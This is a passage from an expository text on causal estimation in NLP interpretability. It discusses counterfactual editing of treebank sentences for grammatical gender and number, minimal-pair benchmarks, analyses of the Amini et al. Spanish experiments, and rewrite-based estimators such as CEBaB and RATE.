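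Some errors remained, as in the French edit *Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien*, where the client is now a woman but the pronoun is still *il* ("he"). The sentence is grammatical if *il* refers to someone else, so a check for grammar alone could miss the mistake. Naik and colleagues trained a French translation system on such data, and it often translated *she* as *il*. They suspect that examples like this one contributed.

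### Minimal pairs from treebanks

Later tools edit far more sentences in far more languages, but they usually make the sentences ungrammatical to build minimal pairs like those in *BLiMP*.

In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) search treebanks for a noun that is the subject of a verb. They discard sentences marked as containing typos or foreign words, and subjects joined by "and", whose number or gender may be unclear. They then change only the verb, turning "The boy walks" into "The boy walk". This yields 128,321 pairs in 101 languages.

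Before making any edits, they check that the language requires agreement. In the Dutch treebanks, a plural subject that comes before its verb has a singular verb about 1% of the time. In Turkish the figure is 84%, so a singular verb there is not an error. If a researcher editing grammatical number in Turkish made a singular subject plural, either a singular or a plural verb would be correct, and the effect might depend on which one the researcher picked.

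These pairs can't be used directly to measure the effect of number on representations. The vectors for *walks* and *walk* after "The boy" may differ because of number, the grammatical error, or both. Changing the subject as well, to "The boys walk", would fix this.

Even then, the average would not represent ordinary text. Jumelet and colleagues found 1.4 million pairs and kept at most 100 for each type of agreement, favouring rarer verb forms and less common distances between subject and verb. This makes the test varied, but anyone estimating an ATE for the original corpus would have to reweight the sentences to match their natural frequencies.

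Real text provides much more variety than templates. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, took Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and books, parsed them automatically and edited them with rules written by linguists. Their 45,000 sentence pairs contain about 24,600 different syntactic patterns and 86,500 different words and punctuation marks. The Russian part of CLAMS, an older templated test of similar size, has 70 patterns and 126 words.

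Automatic parsing allows researchers to use any text but introduces some parsing errors. Treebanks are more reliable but often small. The Urdu benchmark *UrBLiMP* (2025) drew on a treebank of 7,854 sentences, but this did not contain enough examples, so it took the rest from a corpus of about 735 million tokens.

### How often the edits succeed

One native speaker judged 100 of the sentences that Amini and colleagues had edited and found 73% correct (95% confidence interval, 64% to 82%). The rate was 76% for gender and 70% for number, but with about 50 sentences of each kind, this difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval does not account for the possibility that another speaker would have judged some sentences differently.

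Benchmarks that pair grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones report better results. Taktasheva and colleagues had 20 linguistics students check 2,350 pairs, and about 94% passed. But ungrammatical sentences are easier to produce, because one wrong word is enough, while a grammatical counterfactual needs every agreeing word to be right. If a program handled each of three words correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of sentences entirely right.

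Edits meant to make a sentence ungrammatical can also fail. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages that test words like *anymore*, which normally need a negation nearby. When speakers of 17 of the languages checked samples of the pairs, 9.6% of their judgements were that a pair lacked the intended contrast. The figure reached 30% for English, where removing the negation often left a sentence with another acceptable reading. These rates are hard to generalise, because two thirds of a typical sample were the pairs on which models had shown the strongest preferences, right or wrong.

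### What the errors do to the estimate

If the program fails to change a sentence, the two versions have identical vectors and the pair contributes zero. If it changes the noun but not the adjective, producing *La programadora talentoso*, the difference between the vectors includes the effect of the grammatical error as well as the effect of gender.

Suppose that a share q₀ of the edits change nothing and a share q₁ are ungrammatical. Suppose also that the failures are unrelated to the size of the gender effect, and that each ungrammatical edit adds the same error e to the edited sentence's vector. The average estimate is then

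$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\psi_{\text{paired}}] = (1 - q_0)\,\psi - q_1(\pi_{\text{masc}} - \pi_{\text{fem}})\,e$$

where π_masc and π_fem are the proportions of masculine and feminine originals.

If the 24% of gender edits that failed had all changed nothing, the estimate would be 0.76ψ, which has the right direction but is too short. If they had all produced ungrammatical sentences, the estimate would be about ψ − 0.16e, where e is the shared error from ungrammaticality. This error would cancel in a balanced corpus, but in AnCora masculine originals outnumber feminine ones by 67 percentage points. Ungrammatical edits are therefore more worrying than edits that change nothing, because they can change the estimate's direction.

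Unchanged sentences are easy to find by comparing the two texts, and Naik and colleagues removed them. Removing all of them would be slightly too strict for estimating an ATE. *Mi estudiante escribió el código* ("My student wrote the code"), for example, is the same whether the student is a man or a woman, so the effect really is zero and should be included in the average.

Ungrammatical edits are harder to deal with, and there is good evidence that models' vectors reflect them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained on corpus sentences and deliberately damaged versions of them. The probe also distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in collections of linguists' examples, and did so better than the model's probabilities for those sentences.

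*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports similar success with a mass-mean probe, which uses the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. The probe detected errors in *BLiMP* after training only on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. This suggests that different grammatical errors shift the vectors in partly the same direction. If so, some of e is shared across edits, and balancing the corpus removes that part.

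Whether an error matters also depends on the model and the word. An uncorrected *talentoso* can affect the vector for *programadora* in BERT but not in a GPT-style model. There, only an uncorrected article could affect it. The same faulty edits may therefore distort one model's results more than another's.

### A man gives birth

An edit can follow every rule and still produce a strange sentence. The childbirth sentence, *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés*, becomes *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"). *Mujer* and *hombre* are different words, so the program has to treat them as two forms of one lemma, as with *madre* and *padre*. The article changes to match the noun, but the other words stay the same because *dio* isn't marked for gender and *bebés* depends grammatically on the verb.

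There is some evidence that models' vectors vary with this kind of implausibility. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used the difference between a model's representations of probable and improbable events to define a direction in its vector space. Other sentences' positions along that direction correlated well with people's ratings of how likely the events they described were. Part of the difference between the vectors for the two childbirth sentences could therefore come from how unusual the second one is.

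The edit is still correct, because the ATE compares the two genders in the same context, which here is childbirth. Replacing childbirth with something more usual for a man, as in *El hombre tuvo 6 hijos* ("The man had 6 children"), would make the sentence natural again. But it would change the context along with the gender, which is the confounding that the edit was supposed to remove.

In contexts typical of men, the feminine version is instead the unusual one. If the corpus contains similar numbers of both kinds of context, much of the effect of implausibility may cancel in the average, but it will still affect individual pairs.

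Sentences like the one about the programmer, where either gender is plausible, don't have this problem. In a study of grammatical gender, a few sentences about men giving birth probably do little harm. They would be a bigger problem in a study of what a model has learned about men and women, because that includes what is plausible for each.

### Which properties rules can change

Rules work best when word forms mark the property and grammar determines what else must change. Number meets both conditions in most Spanish sentences, and gender does for most nouns that refer to people. Jumelet and colleagues also cover grammatical person, as in "I am" and "he is". They acknowledge that more complex phenomena may be difficult to cover, because their method can only create grammatical violations by changing a word's inflection. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026)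 criticises their benchmark for covering only subject–verb agreement, which current models already handle well.

Even grammatical number can be awkward to edit. Making *bebés* singular in the childbirth sentence gives *6 bebé*, which is ungrammatical. A rule could easily replace 6 with 1, but the edit would then change the stated number of babies as well as a word ending.

Tense causes a similar problem. Taktasheva and colleagues create some of their ungrammatical sentences by giving the verb a tense that clashes with a time expression. Changing "She wrote the code yesterday" to the future tense while keeping it grammatical would also require replacing "yesterday". "Tomorrow" is an obvious replacement, but "next week" also works, and agreement rules don't determine which to use.

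Negation is hard to remove from a sentence when another word depends on it. Güven and colleagues give the example "She does not drink milk anymore". Without the negation it becomes "She drinks milk anymore", which most English speakers would reject. "She still drinks milk" is a natural opposite, but finding it requires knowledge of meaning. They also had to leave out conditionals and comparatives, because such sentences are poorly suited to minimal pairs.

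A review's sentiment is even harder to edit by grammatical rule, since the opposite of "The soup was cold" could be praise for the soup's flavour, its temperature or the size of the bowl.

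## What the Spanish experiments found

Amini and colleagues used their rules to study two properties, gender and number. They posted their first results in May 2022 and published the final version in 2023. They used multilingual or Spanish versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained for longer) and GPT-2, all tiny by current standards. Their findings may not hold for newer models.

The natural sentences came from two treebanks, AnCora and GSD. AnCora consists of newspaper text, while GSD also includes blogs, reviews and Wikipedia articles. For comparison, Amini and colleagues translated 2,740 pairs of template-based English sentences into Spanish. They could then estimate the effect of gender in each of the three sets of sentences and see whether the estimates were similar.

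### Two corpora agree, but the templates differ

An estimated effect is a vector, so the usual way to compare two estimates is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The base version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers. Two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so even a value of 0.5 indicates substantial similarity.

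The paired estimates from AnCora and GSD were very similar, which is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the peculiarities of one corpus. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, because the same program edited both corpora. If the program regularly left a certain kind of adjective unchanged, the mistake would affect both estimates in much the same way.

The estimates from the translated templates had low similarity to those from natural text. Amini and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer natural sentences, since a researcher who used only templates would have found a different effect. But the template pairs and the natural pairs also differ in ways other than naturalness.

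### Did the translation cause the gap?

Before translation, the templated sentences in each pair differed in their pronoun, *he* or *she*, and in an added adjective, *handsome* or *pretty*. The adjectives were presumably there to help the translation system choose the right gender, because the English word "programmer" doesn't indicate one. For example, a pair might be "The handsome programmer called the client because he was late" and "The pretty programmer called the client because she was late".

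The rules for the treebanks would never replace one adjective with another, because they change only an adjective's ending. But if a translation system renders "handsome" as *guapo* and "pretty" as *bonita*, the templated pair contains two different adjectives. Part of the apparent effect of gender on BERT's vector for the noun would then come from the difference between the adjectives. The system might also choose a different verb, or keep the pronoun in one sentence and drop it in the other, since Spanish allows both.

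Random differences of this sort would mostly average out over 2,740 pairs. The adjectives would not, because every pair has the same two. Suppose they add a fixed vector δ to each difference, perpendicular to the true effect ψ. The cosine between the templated estimate and the true effect is then

$$\cos(\psi + \delta, \psi) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2 / \lVert\psi\rVert^2}}$$

If δ is as long as ψ, the cosine is 0.71. For a cosine of 0.3, δ would have to be about 3.2 times as long. The adjectives could therefore explain a moderate gap fairly easily. They could explain a very large gap only if they affected the noun's vector much more than the noun's own gender did, which seems unlikely.

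GPT-2 could help settle the question, because its vector for a word reflects only that word and earlier ones. Spanish adjectives usually follow the noun, so in a sentence like *El programador guapo llamó al cliente* ("The handsome programmer called the client"), the adjective cannot affect GPT-2's vector for *programador*. If templates and treebanks still disagreed on such sentences, the adjectives could not be the reason.

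A better test would translate only the masculine template sentences and have the program produce the feminine versions using the treebank rules. Any remaining gap would come from the sentences themselves, or from errors that the program makes more often in one kind of text. Without such a test, the low similarity shows that these templated pairs are a poor substitute for edited corpus sentences, but not that templates in general are.

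### How much confounding was there?

Amini and colleagues also compared the naive estimator with the paired one on natural text, and the effect on the focus noun with the effect on its determiner, which is usually an article. The cosines were as follows:

| Comparison | Gender | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and paired estimates, focus nouns | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Effect on the focus noun and effect on its determiner | 0.58 | 0.59 |

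For gender, the cosine between the naive and paired estimates is 0.80, so 36% of the naive estimate's squared length (1 − 0.80²) is perpendicular to the paired estimate. For number, this share is only 8%. The simplest explanation is that topic predicts gender much better than it predicts number. A news story about football mostly mentions male players, at least in older corpora, but it can mention one player or several.

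Some of the difference may also be sampling noise. The naive estimator subtracts one average from another, so the smaller group limits its precision. Let V be the total variance of the nouns' vectors within each group, and assume that the nouns are independent. With AnCora's 1,029 masculine and 203 feminine nouns, the expected squared error from sampling is

$$\frac{V}{1029} + \frac{V}{203} \approx 0.006\,V$$

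For number, with 21,294 nouns split evenly between singular and plural, it would be about 0.0002V, roughly 30 times smaller. An uneven split would make it somewhat larger. Noise could account for the whole perpendicular part of the gender estimate only if V were about 95 times the squared length of the gender effect, which is a lot. V is probably large, though, because nouns differ in meaning, spelling, topic and much else, so noise could well account for some of the gap. Noise affects the paired estimator less because shared content cancels.

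### Predicting what the model would have predicted

If the average effect is a good description of what gender does, adding it to a word's vector from one sentence should give something close to the corresponding vector from the edited sentence. To test this, Amini and colleagues shifted a word's vector by the estimated effect and compared the model's resulting predictions for that position with its predictions for the real counterfactual sentence.

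Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. To calculate it, one averages the two sets, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}\!\left(p \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}\!\left(q \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. JS is zero if the two sets are identical, so lower scores are better.

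For number, the naive and paired estimators did about equally well. Their scores on focus nouns were 2.25 and 2.41 on Amini and colleagues' scale. Together with the cosine of 0.96, this suggests that controlling for confounding mattered little for number. A researcher interested only in the average effect of number on Spanish nouns could probably have skipped the editing.

Editing errors may also explain the tie. The naive estimator uses only sentences that people wrote, but the paired estimator relies on edits, and the native speaker who checked a sample judged about 30% of the edits to grammatical number wrong. The paired estimator may remove a little confounding but add a little editing error, with no overall gain. The two estimates differ more for gender, where the edits have more confounding to remove.

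Amini and colleagues also used their estimates to look for gender bias in adjectives. This test has to separate bias from grammatical agreement. A model should give *hermosa* a higher probability than *hermoso* (both "beautiful") after *La programadora*, because grammar requires the feminine form. The model would be biased if "beautiful", in either form, became more likely when the programmer is a woman. Edited pairs suit this test because the occupation and the rest of the sentence stay the same.

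### One word's gender effect is not another's

In the second row of the table, the effects on the noun and on its determiner are more than 50 degrees apart. The gender direction taken from nouns would account for only about a third of the squared length of the average change in articles (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

Differences between articles and nouns may help explain this. Changing *El* to *La* gives the model a different word with its own starting vector, and that word has little meaning besides gender and number. Changing *programador* to *programadora* keeps most of the meaning, but the person is now a woman. The vector for *La* also has to help the model predict or interpret a following noun, while the vector for *programadora* may matter more for a later adjective or pronoun.

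In GPT-2, the two effects can also differ because the model's vector for *La* at the start of a sentence is the same whatever noun comes next. The effect on the article is therefore the same in every sentence that starts with *La*, while the effect on the noun varies with the noun.

So any claim about "the effect of gender on the representation" has to specify which word's representation. This also limits comparisons between studies. A study that averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence can find a different direction from one that uses only the nouns, even if both use the same model and the same edits.

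### Why the main direction resembles the average

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The first principal component is the direction with the greatest variance. Amini and colleagues applied PCA to their pairs and found that the first component tended to align with the ATE. In BERT and RoBERTa, it accounted for roughly 20% of the total variance.

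The alignment could look like independent confirmation of the ATE, but it mostly follows from the way the analysis works. For each pair, they first subtracted the mean of the two vectors. If Δᵢ is the masculine vector minus the feminine one, this leaves +Δᵢ/2 for the masculine version and −Δᵢ/2 for the feminine one. Everything the two sentences share is gone. The covariance matrix that PCA analyses is therefore

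$$C = \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top = \frac{1}{4}\left(\hat\psi\hat\psi^\top + S\right)$$

where ψ̂ is the paired estimate of the ATE and S is the covariance of the individual effects around it. The variance along a direction v of length 1 is

$$v^\top C v = \frac{1}{4}\left[(v \cdot \hat\psi)^2 + v^\top S v\right]$$

The first term is greatest when v points along the ATE. The second depends on how the individual effects scatter. If they scatter about equally in all directions, the second term is the same for every v, and the first component is exactly the direction of the ATE. It points elsewhere only if the effects vary enough along another direction to outweigh the contribution of the average.

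The first principal component of the changes can differ from the ATE. Suppose that changing gender shifts a two-entry vector by (1, 2) in half the sentences and by (1, −2) in the others. The ATE is (1, 0), but the first principal component is the second entry, which has an average squared change of 4, compared with 1 for the first entry. The alignment in Spanish is therefore real but modest evidence that no other direction of variation is this dominant.

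The 20% share is more informative. The first component has at least as much variance as any other direction, including that of the ATE, and the variance along the ATE is at least ‖ψ̂‖²/4. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\psi\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2} \;\le\; \text{share of the first component} \;\approx\; 0.20$$

The left-hand side is the fraction of the individual effects' average squared length that the ATE accounts for. In these two models it is at most about a fifth. So if we used the ATE to predict the change in each sentence's vector, the squared error would be at least about 80% of what we would get by predicting no change.

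If the individual effects have similar lengths, their average cosine with the ATE is at most √0.20 ≈ 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. The effects for two random sentences would have an average cosine of no more than about 0.2. That is still far above the cosine expected for random directions, and a direction with 20% of the variance stands out when an even split would give each direction 0.13%. Changing the gender has a consistent effect on these vectors, but most of the change in a particular vector is specific to the noun or the sentence.

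Failed edits explain little of this variation if they left the sentences unchanged. If every correct gender edit had the same effect and the 24% judged wrong had none, the ATE would still account for 76% of the average squared length. Ungrammatical edits could lower the figure further if their errors pushed the vectors in many directions. But much of the variation is probably genuine. *Actor* becomes *actriz* ("actress"), while *programador* ("programmer") becomes *programadora*, and the model may split one form of a noun into two tokens and the other into three.

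The same figure helps with the puzzle of the templates. Perhaps the templates just contain too few different nouns and structures for the individual quirks to average out. If the ATE accounts for 20% of the average squared length, the spread around it is four times its own squared length. Averaging k independent effects divides this spread by k, so the estimate's cosine with the true ATE is about

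$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4/k}}$$

With 40 independent effects it is already 0.95. It drops to 0.71 only if the templates are so repetitive that 2,740 pairs amount to four independent ones. Lack of variety alone is therefore unlikely to be enough. The templated pairs probably differ systematically from the natural ones, for example in their adjectives, sentence structures or choice of nouns.

### What the fall in probe accuracy means

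The sentence-level gender probes were more than 90% accurate on ordinary text, but that is much less impressive if most of the nouns they were tested on were masculine. In the AnCora data, 84% of the nouns suitable for the gender edit are masculine, so a probe that always answered "masculine" would be right 84% of the time on test sentences with the same proportions.

The fall to around 60% on the counterfactual data is large in any case. If the probe's scores for each gender follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and there are equal numbers of each gender, an accuracy of 90% means that the two distributions are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. An accuracy of 60% means that they are about 0.5 apart. Most of the separation in ordinary text would then come from things correlated with gender, such as topic.

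The sentence vectors can contain more information about gender than an accuracy of 60% suggests. A probe classifies one vector at a time and has to detect the gender of one noun despite all the other differences between sentences. Many sentences also mention several people. The paired estimator subtracts two versions of the same sentence, so it can detect a shift that is too small for a probe to pick up. The two results are compatible because changing the gender of a noun moves the sentence's vector in a fairly consistent direction, but by a small amount compared with the distance between sentences.

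### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No one appears to have replicated the experiments on newer models. Several later studies address related questions about gender and number, but each lacks at least one part of the original design.

In the closest study, *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) compared templates with Wikipedia sentences in Spanish and French, using models from the same generation as those Amini and colleagues used. They studied almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language, and because the nouns were inanimate, they had no counterfactual pairs. Their main method, the naive estimator, did better than two methods based on training a classifier.

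Xiao and Li wanted a direction that captures grammatical gender without the social kind. They removed each candidate direction from the vectors and measured two things: how much of the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns disappeared, and how much of the gap between pairs like *profesor* and *profesora* ("teacher") remained. Their main score is the harmonic mean of the two, and higher is better. The scores for the plain version of the method were:

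| Language | Model | Templates | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | BETO (a Spanish BERT) | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish | Multilingual BERT | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish | XLM-R (a multilingual RoBERTa) | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French | CamemBERT (a French RoBERTa) | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| French | Multilingual BERT | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French | XLM-R | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Wikipedia sentences scored better than templates in three of the six settings, including two of the three for Spanish, and most of the differences are small. These scores don't support Xiao and Li's conclusion that templates give the best gender directions. Templates did remove more of the gap between inanimate nouns in all six settings, but only by 0.007 to 0.016.

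The causal graph may explain why the type of context made so little difference. Putting every noun into the same templates blocks the back-door path through the context but leaves open the path through the choice of noun. If the choice of noun is the main source of confounding here, templates can't help much. Xiao and Li didn't report the cosine between their templated and natural directions, so their results can't be used to check the low similarity that Amini and colleagues found.

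Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. They trained probes for gender, number and other properties on treebank sentences in 23 languages and looked for the features that most influenced the probes. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

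The probes are a weak point because Brinkmann and colleagues trained each one on the sum of the word vectors in a sentence. In a similar sentence-level setting, the earlier Spanish probes relied mostly on information other than the property they were meant to detect. A feature for topics that involve women could influence a gender probe in 15 languages without encoding grammatical gender. The researchers inspected some of the features by hand, and many made sense, including one that responded to plural nouns across languages. To change a model's translations, they used minimal pairs they had designed themselves, so the study doesn't measure the effect of editing a natural sentence.

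Gender and number also overlapped in these models. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words like the French *il* ("he"), which mark both. Spanish articles and adjectives also mark both, so the effects of gender and number that Amini and colleagues estimated separately may depend on each other. For example, making *programador* feminine could have a different effect in the singular than in the plural.

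Other researchers have recently tested which part of the change a model uses. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and 15 languages, including Spanish. They used only templated pairs, such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". For each language, they searched for a single direction in the model's vectors along which swapping the two sentences' values would also swap the verbs the model predicts. Directions found in one language also worked in others, and worked better when the languages had more similar grammar.

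One direction is enough to change the verb, even though the average effect captures at most a fifth of the change in a typical vector. This may be because Boguraev and colleagues chose directions by their influence on the next word, whereas the ATE includes every consistent change, whether or not the model uses it. The remaining four fifths in BERT and RoBERTa could be largely irrelevant to agreement, but this is only a suggestion because the models and sentences differed.

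A study of English supports the same conclusion. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study number in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. In Pythia-70M, only some of the features active on plural nouns affect the verb it predicts. Removing the relevant plural features from a noun like *men* made the model predict a singular verb, and adding them had the opposite effect. The same interventions worked less well with singular features. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model may mark plurals and represent the singular as the absence of a mark.

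An ATE can't detect this asymmetry. Plural minus singular is p whether the plural adds a vector p and the singular adds nothing, or the singular adds −p and the plural adds nothing. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher needs a third case for comparison or has to change the vectors directly.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) studies grammatical number in a LLaMA model and Pythia-70M. It uses natural sentences from the Wikipedia collection of Linzen and colleagues, but changes the models' activations rather than the text. A direct replication of the Spanish experiments would be easier. The treebanks are public, the rules need no new annotation, and a current open model could process both versions of all 1,232 AnCora gender sentences in minutes.

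## Rewriting passages with people or language models

Turning a complaint about a restaurant into praise requires a person or a language model to rewrite it. Either can change almost any property of a text, but both tend to change other properties too.

### Reviews edited by crowdworkers

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers write an average of about 5.6 edited versions of each restaurant review. The edits concern food, service, ambiance and noise, each of which can be positive, negative or unmentioned. In the paper's invented example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," a worker who has to make the food negative might change "Excellent lobster" to "Terrible lobster" and keep the praise for the decor. A worker who has to leave the food unmentioned would remove the mention of lobster.

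Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it a star rating. The majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits. This is good evidence that the edits changed what they were meant to change, but weaker evidence that they changed nothing else, because the labels wouldn't show whether an editor had also made the review longer or more polite. Many edits were also large. On a scale from 0 (identical texts) to 1 (completely different), the distances between originals and edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

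Abraham and colleagues measure effects with the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). Let f be a classifier that gives a score to each possible star rating, and let x be a review by a diner whose evening was u. The effect of changing a concept C, such as the food, to the value c′ is

$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X') \mid do(C = c'),\, U = u] - f(x)$$

The first term is an average because the same diner, after the same evening with worse food, could have written many different reviews. In practice there is usually one edited review x′, so f(x′) − f(x) estimates the individual treatment effect on the classifier's output. To estimate the effect on a representation, a researcher can run the model on the same two texts and subtract the vectors.

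Averaging over pairs of texts gives the following effects, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on a BERT classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. That is fair for food and noise, but service affects the classifier about 45% more strongly than it affects people.

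The averages also depend on which reviews go into them. In people's ratings, changing the food from negative to unmentioned adds 1.37 stars on average, and changing it from unmentioned to positive adds 1.02. These sum to 2.39, but the average for changing it directly from negative to positive is 1.84. For any single review, the two steps must add up to the full change, so the averages must come from different mixes of reviews.

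### Prompting a language model to edit

Language models made this kind of editing much cheaper. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* uses a causal graph to write the prompt. For example, the method prompts the model to change the service from negative to positive and keep the confounders, here food, ambiance and noise, as they are.

The prompt should not hold everything fixed. Suppose the waiter was so rude that the reviewer left before dessert. Leaving early is then a mediator, meaning that the service affects the review partly through it. If the rewriter makes the waiter charming but still has the reviewer leave early, the review no longer makes sense, and the comparison misses part of the effect. The prompt should also let any variable vary if both the property and the outcome influence it, because holding it fixed can create a misleading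 association.

The paper tested its rewrites by comparing the effects estimated from them with those estimated from the crowdworkers' edits. Averaged over five classifiers and three distance measures, the error was 0.32 for ChatGPT given only instructions, 0.30 for ChatGPT also given three examples, and 0.28 for T5, a much smaller model trained on the crowdworkers' edits. T5 may have done better partly because it learned the habits of the same group of crowdworkers whose edits were used to measure the error.

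Generating ten rewrites per review and averaging their effects helped a little. For a BERT classifier, T5's error in straight-line distance fell from 0.42 to 0.36. If the errors of the ten rewrites had been independent and the human edits perfect, it would have fallen to about 0.13 (0.42/√10). Most of the error therefore seems to come from biases that the rewrites share or from flaws in the human edits, and averaging more rewrites would fix neither.

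*Faithful Explanations* also proves that this approach ranks effects correctly, so if the expected estimate is larger for food than for service, the true effect is larger too. The proof depends on the rewrites giving the right prediction on average. This condition can fail if the rewriter regularly changes something besides the intended concept.

### Rewriters also fix typos and tone

Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, almost always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. In one test, it had to rewrite a film review so that the review no longer started with a vowel. The original began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars".

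Rewriting can also change a text's tone. When GPT-4o was asked to lengthen a casual answer about the history of first-person shooters, it also added capital letters and made the answer sound like an encyclopaedia. This is presumably because a language model generates the whole text again instead of editing it in place, and its training has made correct, polished wording much more probable than an exact copy of the typos.

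Reward models, which score answers, may well prefer polished text. If so, comparing an original with its rewrite measures the effects of both the polish and the intended change. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compare the two rewrites. They call this method RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

Suppose positive sentiment adds 2.0 to the score, and every rewritten text scores 0.5 too high because rewriting also tidies it. Suppose also that 80% of the originals are positive, and that a negative original scores 0.

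| Original | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (80%) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| Negative (20%) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 − 0.0 = 2.5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 |

With one rewrite, the average is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.7. With two, it is 2.0, the true effect. One rewrite would also be enough if half the originals were positive, for the same reason that shared errors cancel in a balanced Spanish corpus. But balance doesn't help if the positive and negative originals differ in tidiness. If only the positive reviews contain typos, rewriting improves only those, and the negative reviews produce no matching error to offset theirs.

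The example assumes that the second rewrite adds no further polish, which is reasonable for typos because a corrected typo stays corrected. If each rewrite added another 0.5, the estimates in the last column would be 2.5 and 1.5, and the average would be 2.3. RATE's error would then be as large as that of a single rewrite, but in the opposite direction.

### The estimator and its assumptions

Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has the property if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. For each text, RATE calculates

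$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the property} \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The average over all texts estimates the ATE. Averaging only over texts that originally had the property, or only over those that lacked it, gives the effect on that group.

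To prove that the method works, Reber and colleagues divide a text's attributes into three parts. W is the target property, Z covers attributes that the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and ξ covers those that it might change, such as spelling. They then make two assumptions:

- **The rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** Each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the property or removes it.
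- **The side effects add to the score separately.** The score has the form R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ), so tidying a text adds the same amount whatever its sentiment or topic.

Given these assumptions, a bounded score and a random sample containing texts both with and without the property, RATE is unbiased. Its error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of texts n grows. The main step of the proof is short. For a text that originally had the property, let ξ′ and ξ″ be the side effects of the first and second rewrites. Then

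$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = a(1, z) + \mathbb{E}[b(\xi'')] - a(0, z) - \mathbb{E}[b(\xi')] = a(1, z) - a(0, z)$$

The two b terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution. What remains is the effect of changing the property alone.

The assumption about side effects also rules out any accumulation of them across rewrites, because ξ″ must not depend on how much the first rewrite changed. Reber and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient and say the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can work at all. The theorem doesn't show that any particular rewriter meets the conditions.

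### How RATE did in tests

Nobody knows the true effect of sentiment on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues also tested properties whose effect should be close to zero. They took film reviews from IMDB, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel.

The review about the favourite stars scored −7.6 with typos and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. Comparing the original with one rewrite makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, but RATE's estimates stayed close to it.

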